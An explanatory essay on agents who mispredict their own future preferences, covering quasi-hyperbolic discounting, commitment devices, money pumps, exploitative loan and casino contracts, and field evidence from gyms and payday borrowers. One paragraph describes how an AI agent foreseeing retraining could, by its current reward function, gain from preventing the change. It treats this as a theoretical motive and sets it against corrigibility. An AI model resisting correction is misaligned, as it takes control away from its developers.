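# Agents that misjudge their own future preferences: exploitation, commitment and AI alignment

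## What does it mean for an agent to be wrong about its own future preferences?

In economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options based on its preferences, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Many of its choices achieve their purpose only if it makes certain other choices later. Someone who opens a retirement account today is counting on herself to keep paying in, and someone who leaves a report until Thursday is counting on herself to write it then. These plans depend on the agent's self-model, which is its beliefs about what it will want and choose later. If the self-model is false, the plan can fail without any bad luck, because the saver can receive her salary and still not pay in, and the writer can have Thursday free and still do something else.

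The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a wider family of such problems, in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. Economists have studied one of these problems in particular detail, where the way an agent weighs time makes its later choices conflict with its plans. Most of the vocabulary for the other cases comes from that work.

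### Discounting

To discount a benefit is to give it less weight because it comes later. The standard model in economics, exponential discounting, multiplies a benefit by the same factor δ (delta) for every period of delay. If δ is 0.9 per day, a benefit tomorrow counts for 0.9 of the same benefit today, and one in two days counts for 0.81. Plans made this way stay preferred as time passes, because each day raises the weight of every future benefit by the same ratio, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The economist Robert Strotz (1955) gave an example in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Under a constant rate, 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, so a person who divided her spending between them in 1956 will confirm the division a year later. Strotz also proved that no other rule based only on the length of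 the delay has this property.

The trouble comes from the length of the delay. In Strotz's example, a person may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, and that reason is as strong in June as in August. The number of days left until then is a different sort of reason, because it changes every day.

People do not seem to discount exponentially. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) give a quick argument in *Present Bias*. Suppose a man cares 1 percent more about his well-being today than about his well-being tomorrow. If he discounts exponentially, his discount factor for a year is 0.99^365, or about 0.026, so he cares roughly 40 times more about his well-being now than about his well-being a year from now. Nobody is that impatient. A constant discount rate cannot produce both noticeable impatience over a day and only moderate impatience over a year.

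Psychologists proposed hyperbolic discounting instead, in which a benefit at delay x gets the weight 1/(1 + kx), with k setting the steepness. The weight drops quickly at first and then flattens out. Economists mostly use a simpler formula, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs its own welfare against that of its descendants, and which David Laibson applied in the 1990s to a single person at different times:

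U(t) = u(t) + β × [δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + δ³·u(t+3) + …]

Here u(t) is the agent's enjoyment in period t, and U(t) is the value the agent places on the whole stream in period t. Present enjoyment counts in full. All later enjoyment is discounted exponentially and also multiplied by β (beta), which is the same for tomorrow as for ten years from now. The formula reduces to exponential discounting when β is 1, and the agent has a present bias when β is below 1. The other common name for the formula is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, as in Sarver's *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024).

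Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent's ranking of two benefits can flip while both are still in the future, whereas under the β formula it can flip only when one of them becomes immediate. Some experiments delay every option so that nothing pays off at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin count it in favour of the β formula when such experiments find little departure from exponential discounting, though they admit that there is little direct evidence comparing the β formula with hyperbolic discounting.

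### One reversal

Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, so there is no other discounting. The agent can have 10 units of enjoyment on day 1 or 15 on day 2. The example uses enjoyment rather than dollars because discounting depends on when a person experiences a benefit. Someone who can borrow and save freely has no reason to let impatience decide between two payment dates, because she can take whichever sum is worth more and spend it when she likes.

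On day 0 both benefits lie in the future, so both lose half their value. The 10 is worth 5 and the 15 is worth 7.5, so the agent prefers to wait for the 15. On day 1 the 10 is immediate and worth its full 10, while the 15 is still a day away and worth 7.5. The agent now prefers the 10, even though it has learned nothing new and the options are the same.

An exponential discounter does not reverse its preference in this way, however impatient it is. With δ at 0.8, it values the earlier option at 8 and the larger, later one at 9.6 on day 0, then at 10 and 12 on day 1, so it prefers the larger one both times. With δ at 0.5, the values are 5 and 3.75, then 10 and 7.5, so it prefers the earlier one both times. A hyperbolic discounter with k at 0.75 does reverse. It prefers the larger option on day 0, when the values are about 5.7 and 6, but the earlier one on day 1, when they are 10 and about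 8.6.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives a more familiar version, involving unpleasant work. If asked on 1 February, nearly everyone would rather do seven hours of it on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. But when 1 April comes, most people are apt to put it off until 15 April. The paper presents this as a casual observation, not an experimental result.

An agent is time-inconsistent when it will not later want to carry out the plan that is best by its present preferences. Discounting is one of several causes. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) describes a gambler who enters a casino planning to keep playing while he is winning and to leave if he loses, but then does the opposite. In the model, he does this because he distorts probabilities, and delay plays no part.

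### What the agent wants, and what it expects to want

The arithmetic above determines what the agent prefers on each day, but not what it believes on day 0 about its preferences on day 1. We write β̂ for the value the agent believes its future β will have. Four kinds of agent can have the same true β of 0.5 and face the same choice between 10 and 15, but differ in what they believe about their future β.

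A naive agent believes that its later selves will share its present preferences. On day 0 it gives day 1 and day 2 equal weight, since both are in the future, and it expects to weight them equally tomorrow too. It is biased toward the present today but expects not to be tomorrow, so β̂ is 1. It therefore plans to wait for the 15 and expects to follow through, but on day 1 it takes the 10.

A sophisticated agent has β̂ equal to 0.5 and correctly predicts that it will take the 10. Strotz described two ways it can respond. The first is to find a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises the options its later self would otherwise take. Strotz opened his paper with Odysseus, who orders his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. On day 0 the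 agent in the example values the 15 at 7.5 and the 10 at 5, so it would give up as much as 2.5 units of immediate enjoyment to put the 10 out of reach. If no commitment device is available, the agent can plan on getting 10 and avoid making other arrangements that depend on the 15. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the agent will actually follow.

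Hu and Zhou describe naive and sophisticated planning as two procedures. The naive agent solves the whole problem again at every date and carries out only the first step of each solution. The sophisticated agent starts from the last date and works backwards, treating each later choice as fixed when it makes an earlier one.

A partially naive agent falls between these two. It expects its preferences to change but underestimates by how much, so β̂ lies between the true β and 1. If β̂ is 0.8, the agent expects the 15 to look like 12 on day 1, so it wrongly expects to wait. If β̂ is 0.6, it expects the 15 to look like 9 and correctly predicts that it will take the 10. It is still wrong about its preferences, but here the error is harmless. The prediction changes at β̂ = 2/3, where the agent expects the two options to look equal.

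The fourth type, the resolute agent, differs from the others in how it acts, whatever it forecasts. It carries out an earlier plan even though its present preferences favour departing from it. On day 1 it can take the 10, which it now values at 10, while it values the 15 at only 7.5. It waits for the 15 anyway because that was the plan. Odysseus at the mast is not resolute in this sense, because the ropes leave him no choice.

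Strotz drew the first of these distinctions. He called a person who fails to notice the conflict a "spendthrift", and contrasted him with one who notices it and either binds himself or plans around it. The labels "naive" and "sophisticated" came later, apparently from Pollak in 1968, according to Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*. For decades economists then worked almost entirely with the sophisticated agent. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) formally modelled partial naivety in *Choice and Procrastination*. For simplicity, they assume that the agent is certain of a single value of β̂. They also found a more general form of the threshold from the example above. In any given situation, an agent needs some minimum degree of naivety before it puts a task off disastrously, but for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is a situation in which it will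 do so.

Having bad preferences is different from having false beliefs about them. Naive and sophisticated agents in these models have the same preferences, including the same β, and differ only in what they expect their future preferences to be. Strotz saw nothing plainly irrational in a person whose plans change with the date, provided the person takes the coming conflict into account. Whether the day-0 or day-1 ranking deserves more respect is a question about values, and economists disagree over it. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run view, which amounts to judging everything with β set to 1. The naive agent is mistaken whichever ranking deserves more respect, because it wrongly predicted what it would prefer on day 1.

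An agent's mistake about its future preferences may not affect its behaviour, as the agent with β̂ at 0.6 illustrates. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* also describes Pollak's finding that when enjoyment grows with the logarithm of consumption, naive and sophisticated consumers spend identically, even though the naive consumer keeps revising her plan.

Where the mistake does show, other people may be able to profit from it. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves it worse off for certain. In the textbook case, which Gustafsson (2022) uses in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the agent's preferences don't change over time. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back, so it ends up with A again but less money. A trader can exploit a ranking that reverses between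 day 0 and day 1 in a similar way, since the agent may pay to swap one way and later pay to swap back.

### Three kinds of revision

An agent may want something different tomorrow for reasons other than present bias. Here, "revision" means any later change in what an agent values or in how it weighs time, whatever the cause. To compare the causes, suppose that the 15 units come from a concert on day 2, and that on day 1 the agent gives up the concert and takes the 10 units instead.

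It may have done so out of present bias, as in the original example. In that case, the agent applies the same formula on both days, and only the date it counts as "now" has changed. Naivety about present bias is therefore an odd mistake, because an agent that notices its bias today already has what it needs to forecast tomorrow's.

The agent may instead have lost its taste for music overnight. That is a change of goal, and knowing β on day 0 would not have helped to predict it. Behaviour alone may not reveal such a change. Strotz thought that most people are born overvaluing the near future and that parents and social pressure train them out of it. He supposed that this training changes some people's tastes, while others only learn to act as if their tastes had changed, and occasionally binge.

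An agent may also change its plans for an evening because it has heard that the band has cancelled. Its goal, an enjoyable evening, has not changed, but it has learned more about how to reach it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the plainer example of a person who thinks smoking is worth the money, then learns that it causes lung cancer and reconsiders. The entry classes this as an update, not a contradiction in preferences. Its example of real inconsistency is someone who decides on Tuesday that she should not drink before the weekend, however tempted, and on Wednesday buys whisky and drinks it at once.

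A rough test of whether a changed choice comes from learning, rather than from present bias or a change of taste, is whether the day-0 agent would endorse it if it knew everything the day-1 agent knows. It would if the band has cancelled, but not if the agent has a present bias, because then it already knew everything relevant. If its taste for music is about to vanish, it would probably still want its later self to go. So an agent has no reason to guard its plans against learning, but by its present preferences it may have good reason to guard them against the other two. Real changes of mind often mix learning with a change of goal, and the test can't clearly classify those.

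Artificial agents are routinely revised. Developers retrain and update AI systems, and users change their instructions halfway through a job. In the idealised agents that theorists study, a reward function defines the agent's goal by scoring outcomes, so replacing that function imposes a new goal from outside. An AI agent that plans as if its later actions will always serve its present reward function is like the naive agent, and someone who knows that a change is coming may be able to exploit its plans. An agent that foresees the change is like Odysseus, except that binding itself would work against its developers. Judged by its present reward function, it may do better to prevent the change. An accurate self-model, which mostly looks like an advantage in people, can therefore also give an AI agent a motive to resist correction. Developers generally want an agent to be corrigible, which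 means that it does not resist being corrected, modified or shut down by those responsible for it.

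## How does a false forecast of one's own preferences become a loss?

An agent that misforecasts its own preferences begins to lose by it once it buys an option or signs a contract that is worth having only if the forecast is true.

### Swapping a ticket and swapping it back

Suppose the agent has β = 0.5 and δ = 1 and holds a ticket that yields 10 units of enjoyment on day 1. A trader holds a ticket that yields 15 units on day 2, and on either day he will swap one ticket for the other for a fee of 1 unit. The fee is enjoyment the agent loses on the day of the swap, for example by running a dull errand for the trader, so it counts in full on that day.

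On day 0, as before, the agent values the 10 at 5 and the 15 at 7.5, so it pays the fee of 1 to swap the 10 for the 15. On day 1 its preference reverses, because it now values the 10 at 10 and the 15 still at 7.5, so it pays another 1 to swap back. It has paid 2 and holds the ticket it started with.

The agent knew on day 0 that the trader would return. It went ahead because it expected to turn him down, since it believed that on day 1 it would give the 15 full weight and compare it with 10 less the fee. Had it forecast correctly, it would have valued the first swap at half of 9, less the fee of 1, which is 3.5, and it would have kept a ticket worth 5. (If the agent had not known that the trader would return, its mistake would have been about the trader, and a correct forecast of its own preferences would not have saved it.)

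The trader could charge more than 1. The agent would pay up to 2.5 for the swap each day, so the trader could take almost 5 in total, nearly half of what the ticket yields.

A trader has to charge more to exploit a nearly sophisticated agent. Suppose β̂ is 0.51. If swapping back costs 1, the agent expects to value the later ticket at 15 × 0.51, or 7.65, and swapping back at 9. It foresees that it will swap back, so it refuses the first trade. If swapping back costs 2.4, the agent expects to value swapping back at only 7.6. It therefore expects to keep the later ticket and accepts the first trade. On day 1, however, it values the later ticket at only 7.5, so it swaps back and pays the 2.4.

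Laibson's (2018) lecture slides, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, work out how far a monopolist could exploit a naive consumer whose β is also 0.5 and whose enjoyment grows with the logarithm of consumption. She starts with 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on three successive days. The monopolist offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead. She likes this just as well because it gives her equal amounts on the two later days, which is what she expects to want. On the second day he offers 1.84 and 0.92 in place of the two equal amounts, and she accepts that too. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, less on every day than she had at the start.

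### A loan with an expensive way out

A lender can build both steps into one contract. Suppose that on day 0 he offers a loan that the borrower can repay with 10 on day 1 or with a larger amount R on day 2. She wants it for a trip next month that is worth 12 to her. On day 0 she gives the trip and both repayments the same weight because they are all in the future, so she would take the loan if she expected to repay 10, but not if she expected to repay more than 12.

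On day 1 she gives the 10 full weight and R half weight, so she defers whenever R is below 20. On day 0 she predicts this choice using β̂ instead of β, so she expects to pay on time whenever R is above 10/β̂. If R is between 10/β̂ and 20, she expects on day 0 to pay on time but defers on day 1.

| Believed β | Expects to pay on time if R is above | Actually defers if R is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
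| 0.7 | 14.29 | 20 |
| 0.51 | 19.61 | 20 |

As her forecast improves, the range of R that traps her narrows from below, but its upper end stays the same, so the most she can lose does not change. If the lender sets R at 19.90, he traps all three borrowers, and each pays 19.90 for a trip worth 12. The lender does need a more accurate estimate of her true β as her forecast improves, to within about 2 percent when her forecast is 0.51. If he guesses slightly too low and asks for 20.10, she pays the 10 on time.

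Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, model a competitive credit market based on this gap. A consumer borrows c in period 0 and repays q in period 1 and r in period 2. Repaying x lowers her welfare by k(x), which rises more and more steeply with x. Judged from period 0, her welfare is c − k(q) − k(r), so it is best to spread the repayment evenly. In period 1 she instead minimises k(q) + β·k(r), which tempts her to push repayment into period 2. In the basic version, lenders know both β and β̂, and they compete until none makes a profit.

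The contract that survives this competition contains two repayment schedules. She signs because she expects to choose the first, a decoy with cheap terms under which she would repay the whole debt in period 1. When the time comes, she chooses the second, which lets her put off much of the repayment for a large penalty.

For example, if k(x) = x²/2 and β = 0.5, a sophisticated borrower borrows 2, repays 1 in each period, and has a welfare of 1. A borrower with any β̂ above 0.5 borrows 3 and expects to repay the debt in a single payment of about 1.73. The lender would lose money if she did, but he knows she won't. She repays 1 and then 2, so her welfare is 0.5 instead of the 1.5 she expected. These amounts don't depend on her exact β̂, so a borrower with a β̂ of 0.51 does exactly as badly as one with a β̂ of 1.

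Nobody gains what she loses, since the lender lends 3 and gets 3 back. She is worse off because she underestimated how burdensome the loan would be and so borrowed too much, and because she repaid too late.

Heidhues and Kőszegi saw the same structure in American credit cards, which were free to use for anyone who cleared the balance within the month but charged interest on every purchase if even a dollar was left unpaid. They proposed banning large penalties for deferring small repayments. If the fee must be proportional to the amount deferred, a small error about β causes only a small error about repayment. That helps borrowers who are nearly sophisticated, but very naive ones may need further protection, such as a cap on the interest rate.

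A false forecast does no harm in this market unless the borrower's preferences also conflict over time. Heidhues and Kőszegi considered a borrower who misjudges how painful repayment will be in one period compared with the other, but who wants to divide the repayment according to the pain both before and after she signs. Competing lenders give her the best possible contract, though a monopolist could still profit from her mistake. A borrower who underestimates her self-control isn't harmed either. A lender could mislead her only by making her think she will repay later than she really will, and that wouldn't persuade her to sign because, when she signs, she doesn't want to repay later.

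### When customers sort themselves

A seller who doesn't know how naive each customer is can offer a menu that separates customers by what they choose. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) gives the example of a casino. A visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6 to do so. After playing, he will be willing to pay up to $5 for each of ten more games. The casino offers either games at $6 each, or a free first game with ten more available for $49.99. A naive visitor expects to stop after one game, so he takes the free one, and then pays $49.99 for ten more. A sophisticated visitor chooses the $6 price because he knows it will be too high to tempt him after the first game.

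In the general model, a monopolist faces customers whose tastes will change from utility function u to utility function v. Each customer believes with probability θ that his tastes will not change. The monopolist designs contracts for naive customers around an "imaginary" action, which they would choose if their tastes did not change, and a "real" action, which they do choose. He earns more from customers with a higher θ. *Long-Term Employment Relations When Agents are Present Biased* (Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz, 2017) describes the same arrangement between employers and workers. Naive workers plan to choose a "virtual" contract later but end up with a "real" one.

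In Eliaz and Spiegler's casino model, customers with a low θ do well. The monopolist sells them a contract that commits them to what they originally wanted, and exploits only customers whose naivety is above a threshold. In the basic credit model, even slight naivety led to a large loss. The results differ because the models represent a small error differently. A nearly sophisticated borrower is certain of a β̂ that is slightly too high, and so gives no probability to the true value. A nearly sophisticated casino customer gives most of the probability to the preferences they will actually have, which leaves the seller little to exploit.

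Heidhues and Kőszegi extended their model to cover both cases. The borrower's loss depends on the probability she gives to having more self-control than she really has. In the numerical example, she loses 0.5 if that probability is 1, about 0.06 if it is one half, and about 0.001 if it is one in ten. They argue that a probability of about one half is typical, since even a belief that clusters tightly around the true β usually has about half its weight on the optimistic side. So the loss doesn't disappear as the cluster tightens. But a tiny error causes as large a loss as a huge one only if the borrower is sure of herself, and someone with ordinary doubts loses much less.

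### Whose loss is it?

The agent has lost out whether we go by its day 0 or its day 1 preference about the ticket, because on both days it would rather have its 10 than be 2 short.

The casino case is harder to judge. Before he sits down, the visitor wants only one game, so he would think $49.99 a terrible price. After the first game, the remaining ten are worth $50 to him, so by his later preferences he has gained a cent. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that one must also choose whose forecast to treat as correct. They assume that the firm is right about the customer and the customer is wrong, because firms study many customers and know their weaknesses. The optimal contracts would be the same without that assumption, but the conclusion that the customer has been fooled depends on it.

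Heidhues and Kőszegi measure welfare by what the borrower wants in period 0. Their reason, which comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin, is that present bias plays out over many short periods, and only one self wants special treatment for a particular week, while all the earlier selves wanted to treat it like any other. The choice of welfare measure matters little in their model, because the borrower overborrows so much that her later selves suffer too. In the numerical example, even judged by her impatient period 1 preferences, she faces a repayment cost of 1.5, compared with 0.75 for a sophisticated borrower.

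*Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, a recent draft by Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), replaces the present-biased borrower with one whose patience varies at random from period to period, and who may overestimate how often she will be patient. Her preferences are consistent, in that she makes a plan for each possible degree of patience and carries it out, so there is only one standard by which to judge her welfare. Competing firms offer her much the same contract as they offer the present-biased borrower, with worse terms for consuming early. But by her own standard she often consumes too late rather than too early, because the contract is designed for a degree of patience she seldom has.

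The penalties remain even when the borrower's beliefs about her patience are correct, and in that case no regulator facing the same constraints as the firms could make her better off. Heidhues and Kőszegi had argued that natural models with consistent, rational borrowers would produce roughly the opposite contract. If Chatterjee and Garrett are right, the existence of late fees is weak evidence that the people paying them have misjudged themselves.

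The question is even harder when an agent's goal changes. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make tables. Its tables have square legs, so it doesn't need its lathe and sells it to a trader for 1. Overnight, its only goal becomes making bowls, which requires a lathe, so it buys the old one back for 9. The trader has made 8, and the two trades together look like a money pump.

It is clearly a loss by the standard of the new goal, because the agent has the same lathe and 8 less to spend on wood for bowls. It is hard to find any loss by the standard of the old goal, though. The agent was going to spend its money on bowls once its goal had changed, so the 9 would not have gone towards tables anyway. If the agent spent the 1 on table legs on the afternoon of the sale, it even did slightly better by the old goal. An agent that cared only about tables and knew exactly how its goal would change could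 have sold the lathe just as readily.

The false forecast did set back the old goal, because an agent that foresaw the change would have spent its savings of 9 on timber for tables while it still wanted tables. So the trade itself doesn't seem to set back both goals, unless the agent also has a lasting need for money, such as a reserve for repairs. In that case, it is 8 short by that measure both before and after the change.

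The trader may also cause the change in preferences rather than wait for it. Eliaz and Spiegler note that their results would still hold if something in the first period caused the change of tastes, as when a firm gives away a free trial to get people hooked. Someone might simply pay an artificial agent to accept a new goal.

### Do competition or refusal to trade put a stop to it?

Economists have long used money pumps to argue that certain preferences can be ignored. Laibson distinguishes two versions. In one, people with such preferences would trade themselves into bankruptcy and stop mattering to the economy. In the other, ruinous sequences of trades are rare in practice, so the preferences that would cause them must be rare too.

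The rarity of money pumps is no evidence that people's preferences are consistent or their forecasts accurate. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that in a competitive market no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. The proof allows her any beliefs about her own future behaviour, and almost any preferences, provided that her enjoyment in one period doesn't depend on what she consumed in another. In the ticket example, a second trader could charge 0.5 and take the first one's business, and a third could undercut the second. If swapping tickets costs the traders nothing, the fee falls to zero, and the agent swaps there and back for free. Laibson's consumer likewise moves from 3, 2 and 1 to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and then back to 3, 2 and 1. She is still wrong about herself, but she loses nothing.

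The theorem protects naive agents only if rival traders compete at every step and trading is free. A monopolist can still exploit them. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs make pumps plausible again, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. If every ticket swap involves one unit's worth of paperwork, the naive agent still ends up 2 units short, though no trader has gained anything.

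The theorem also concerns how much the consumer has, not how well off she is. In Laibson's example, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days and trades in a competitive market to reach 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6 and nobody has pumped her, yet her self on each of the three days would have preferred the original amounts. Her false forecast doesn't cause this loss, since a sophisticated consumer with the same preferences who couldn't bind herself would end up in the same place. A false forecast does harm the borrower in Heidhues and Kőszegi, although she too receives as much as she repays. Her loss comes from the size and timing of the loan, so it is consistent with the theorem.

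Defenders of competition reply that naive customers are valuable, so firms will compete for them with generous offers and the profits will flow back to them. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka partly accept this in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, but argue that firms can't make the opening offer too generous. If a bank paid people handsomely to open accounts, people with no use for an account would open one, take the money and avoid the fees. This risk limits how low firms can set the opening price, and they keep whatever profit remains. (The naive customers in this part of their work overlook a hidden fee, whereas those in the loan example misjudge themselves.) Competition may not inform naive customers either. Laibson shows that a bank with honest prices gains little by explaining its rivals' fees, because a customer who understands them does best to stay with her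 current bank, enjoy the cheap account that naive customers subsidise, and avoid the fees herself.

Gottlieb and Zhang (2020), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, extended the credit model from three periods to any number and found that the loss fades as the number grows. In each period the consumer plans to cut back in return for more later, but then puts the sacrifice off. Her consumption therefore stays smooth until the final period, which counts for little in a long contract. This result requires that firms know her present bias and can stop her from signing with anyone else. The loss persists if she can deal with several lenders at once, as credit-card holders can, or if the contract is about effort instead of consumption. When a single firm has all the bargaining power, the outcome still becomes efficient over a long horizon, but by her long-run preferences she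 would have been better off never dealing with the firm.

The freedom to change lenders does not obviously protect a borrower. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's short model, a borrower who could refinance in period 1 without a penalty would never repay more than she had expected. But they suspect that over a longer horizon she would put off looking for a better loan, or find one and make the same mistake again. Gottlieb and Zhang show that no firm can help her save if she is free to sign with other lenders, because she can always undo a savings plan by borrowing elsewhere.

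An agent could also protect itself by refusing to trade. A rule against paying to reverse an earlier swap, for example, would have saved the ticket-holder its second fee. But a naive agent sees no need for such a rule, because it doesn't expect to be tempted. It might adopt one after losing money on a few round trips, if it learned from them, though field studies of borrowers and gym members suggest that many people do misjudge themselves in this way. The rule wouldn't help someone who had already taken out the loan, because on day 1 she has no offer to refuse and must choose between paying 10 now and owing 19.90 tomorrow.

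## Do people mispredict their own preferences, and does experience correct them?

The best-known evidence that people misjudge themselves outside the laboratory comes from three health clubs in New England. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, tracked 7,752 members over three years using billing records and card swipes at each visit. At the two more expensive clubs, a new member could buy a ten-visit pass for $100 or pay $70 to $85 a month for unlimited visits. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year.

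Of the members who paid full price, 866 started with a monthly contract. In their first six months they paid an average of $75.26 a month and visited 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit, when the pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit. The average monthly member spent $1,423 over the whole membership and could have saved $614 of that.

These figures alone don't prove that members misjudged themselves, because a sophisticated member might choose the flat fee to make each further visit free and so give her later self one less reason to stay at home. But members also let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and cancelling, at a cost of $187, although they only had to send a letter or tell someone at the desk. And monthly members were 17 percent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after the first year,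 even though they had paid extra for the freedom to leave. A member who knew she would put off cancelling would have had little reason to pay for that freedom.

Forgetfulness could explain the late cancellations, but not why members chose the contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier concede that pressure from sales staff could explain most of what they found. They prefer to explain it by members' overconfidence, either about their future self-control or about how efficiently they would fit exercise into their lives. Members who made the second mistake misjudged their schedules but may have predicted their preferences correctly. The attendance records are consistent with either mistake.

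DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 health-club users in a Californian shopping mall, rather than the members of the three clubs, about their expectations. The respondents predicted an average of 9.5 visits in the coming month, while the members averaged 4.17. Thirty of the 48 preferred the pass when told to assume five visits a month.

Whether experience helped depended on the contract. Annual members who renewed came 5.98 times a month in their second year, compared with 4.36 for all annual members in their first, and their price per visit fell from $15.22 to $11.32. Much of this improvement probably came from infrequent visitors dropping out, which required no action. Monthly members' visits fell to 3.63 a month in the second half-year, and their price per visit rose to $22.56. They had the same chance to notice that they rarely went, but they had to cancel to act on it, and cancelling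 is a small chore that is easy to put off.

### Predicting one's own work

In Augenblick and Rabin's *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), 100 participants chose over seven weeks how many unpleasant transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted what they would choose when the work became immediate. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83.

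Participants foresaw very little of their present bias. They understood 9 to 18 percent of it, according to the abstract of another version of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. A person whose β is 0.83 would therefore believe it to be about 0.97 or 0.98 (this believed value is written β̂), which is close to complete naivety. The calculation assumes that people discount pay in the same way as effort, and they may not. Still, the experiment had no sales staff and no subscription to forget to cancel, so it rules out two of the rival explanations for the gym results.

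### Borrowers who have done it before

Experienced payday borrowers seem to predict their own behavior much better. A payday loan is a small, expensive advance that many borrowers renew when it falls due. Allcott and co-authors (2022) compared how much such borrowers expected to borrow again with what they later did. They also estimated β̂ from how much borrowers would pay for an incentive to borrow less, since a borrower who expects to be impatient later has a reason to pay for something that restrains her.

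*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) reports the resulting estimates of β and β̂ as 0.73 and 0.92 for inexperienced borrowers, who therefore foresaw about 30 percent of their bias. For experienced borrowers, both estimates were 0.86, so their forecasts were accurate.

The gap between β̂ and β closes among experienced borrowers, mostly because the estimate of β rises by more than twice as much as β̂ falls. If borrowers had simply learned the truth about themselves, β̂ should have fallen to 0.73 and β should have stayed the same. Allcott and co-authors suggest that borrowers may have understood their present bias all along and learned how painful repayment is. It is also possible that people who borrow often differ from people who don't, in which case nobody's β need have changed.

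Allcott and co-authors also offered the experienced borrowers money to borrow less in future. These borrowers overestimated how far they would cut back, much as the inexperienced borrowers did, which casts doubt on the idea that experienced borrowers had an accurate self-model.

### How a false self-model can survive the evidence

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack offer a different explanation, in which people learn to predict their own behavior but misunderstand the reasons for it. The agent in their model never doubts its view of its own motives, so when it does something it hadn't expected, it concludes that it was mistaken about the world. In one of their examples, a student goes to too many parties and comes to believe that parties are more fun than they are.

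Suppose, for example, that each hour at an average party gives the student 6 units of fun and costs him 4 units the next day. Staying for *a* hours also costs him *a*²/2 in tiredness that night. The best number of hours for him to stay is then the fun per hour minus the next-day cost per hour, multiplied by the weight he gives that cost. His long-run preferences give it full weight, so he should stay for 6 − 4 = 2 hours. But his β is 0.5, so on the night the next-day cost counts for only 2, and he stays for 6 − 2 = 4 hours. He had expected to stay for 2 because he is fully naive, with a β̂ of 1.

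The student can't observe exactly how much fun an hour will be, so he estimates it by averaging his general opinion of parties, which starts at the correct value of 6, with his impression of the party he is at. Later he remembers how long he stayed but not his impression, so he infers the impression from the length of his stay. He assumes that he gave the next day its full weight of 4, in which case staying for 4 hours would have made sense only if he had estimated the fun at 8 an hour. Since his general opinion was 6, he concludes that his impression was 10, when it was actually 6.

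He makes the same mistake after every party, so his general opinion rises from 6 until it settles at 10. He then averages that opinion with his true impression of 6, rates the fun at 8 and stays for 6 hours. When he looks back, he again infers that his impression was 10, which matches his opinion. When he looks ahead, he subtracts the full next-day downside of 4 from 10 and correctly predicts that he will stay for 6 hours. So nothing he can remember contradicts his opinion of parties or of himself.

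In general, if Θ is the true average fun, κ the next-day harm and l the weight the agent gives its general opinion, the belief settles at Θ + (β̂ − β)κ/(1 − l). With l at one half, this gives the 10 in the example. Oddly, this means that the more harmful an activity is, the more a naive agent comes to overrate its fun.

The student wrongly believes that he gives the next day full weight, and this belief has made him behave worse by that standard. With full weight on the next day, an average evening is worth 2 if he stays for 2 hours, 0 if he stays for 4, and −6 if he stays for 6. A sophisticated student with the same β would have left after 4 hours. Six hours is too long even by the student's impatient preferences at the party, where he values staying for 4 hours at 8 and staying for 6 hours at 6.

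Heidhues and colleagues prove that this happens whatever motive the agent is wrong about, provided that what it learns about the world pushes its present and future choices in the same direction. A naive person who keeps skipping exercise concludes that exercise is more unpleasant than it is, and then skips more of it. They apply the same reasoning to an employer who sincerely but wrongly believes he is unprejudiced. To explain why he keeps turning down applicants from one group, he decides that they are less deserving, and then discriminates more than he would if he admitted his prejudice.

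The condition fails when people are deciding when to do something. Suppose a naive worker keeps putting work off and concludes that he is usually very busy. On an ordinary day he then thinks he is less busy than usual, so he does the work. Heidhues and colleagues show that his false belief can exactly cancel his present bias, though in other versions of the model he takes on too much work too early.

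The model depends heavily on the assumptions that the agent forgets its reasons (or never had access to them) and that it never revises its opinion of its own motives. A person who remembered what the parties were like would soon notice that they weren't that good. McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026) have registered an experiment, *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, that adds recall tasks to Augenblick and Rabin's design to test whether people allow for present bias when they recall and judge their past behaviour.

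### When an accurate forecast comes from a naive agent

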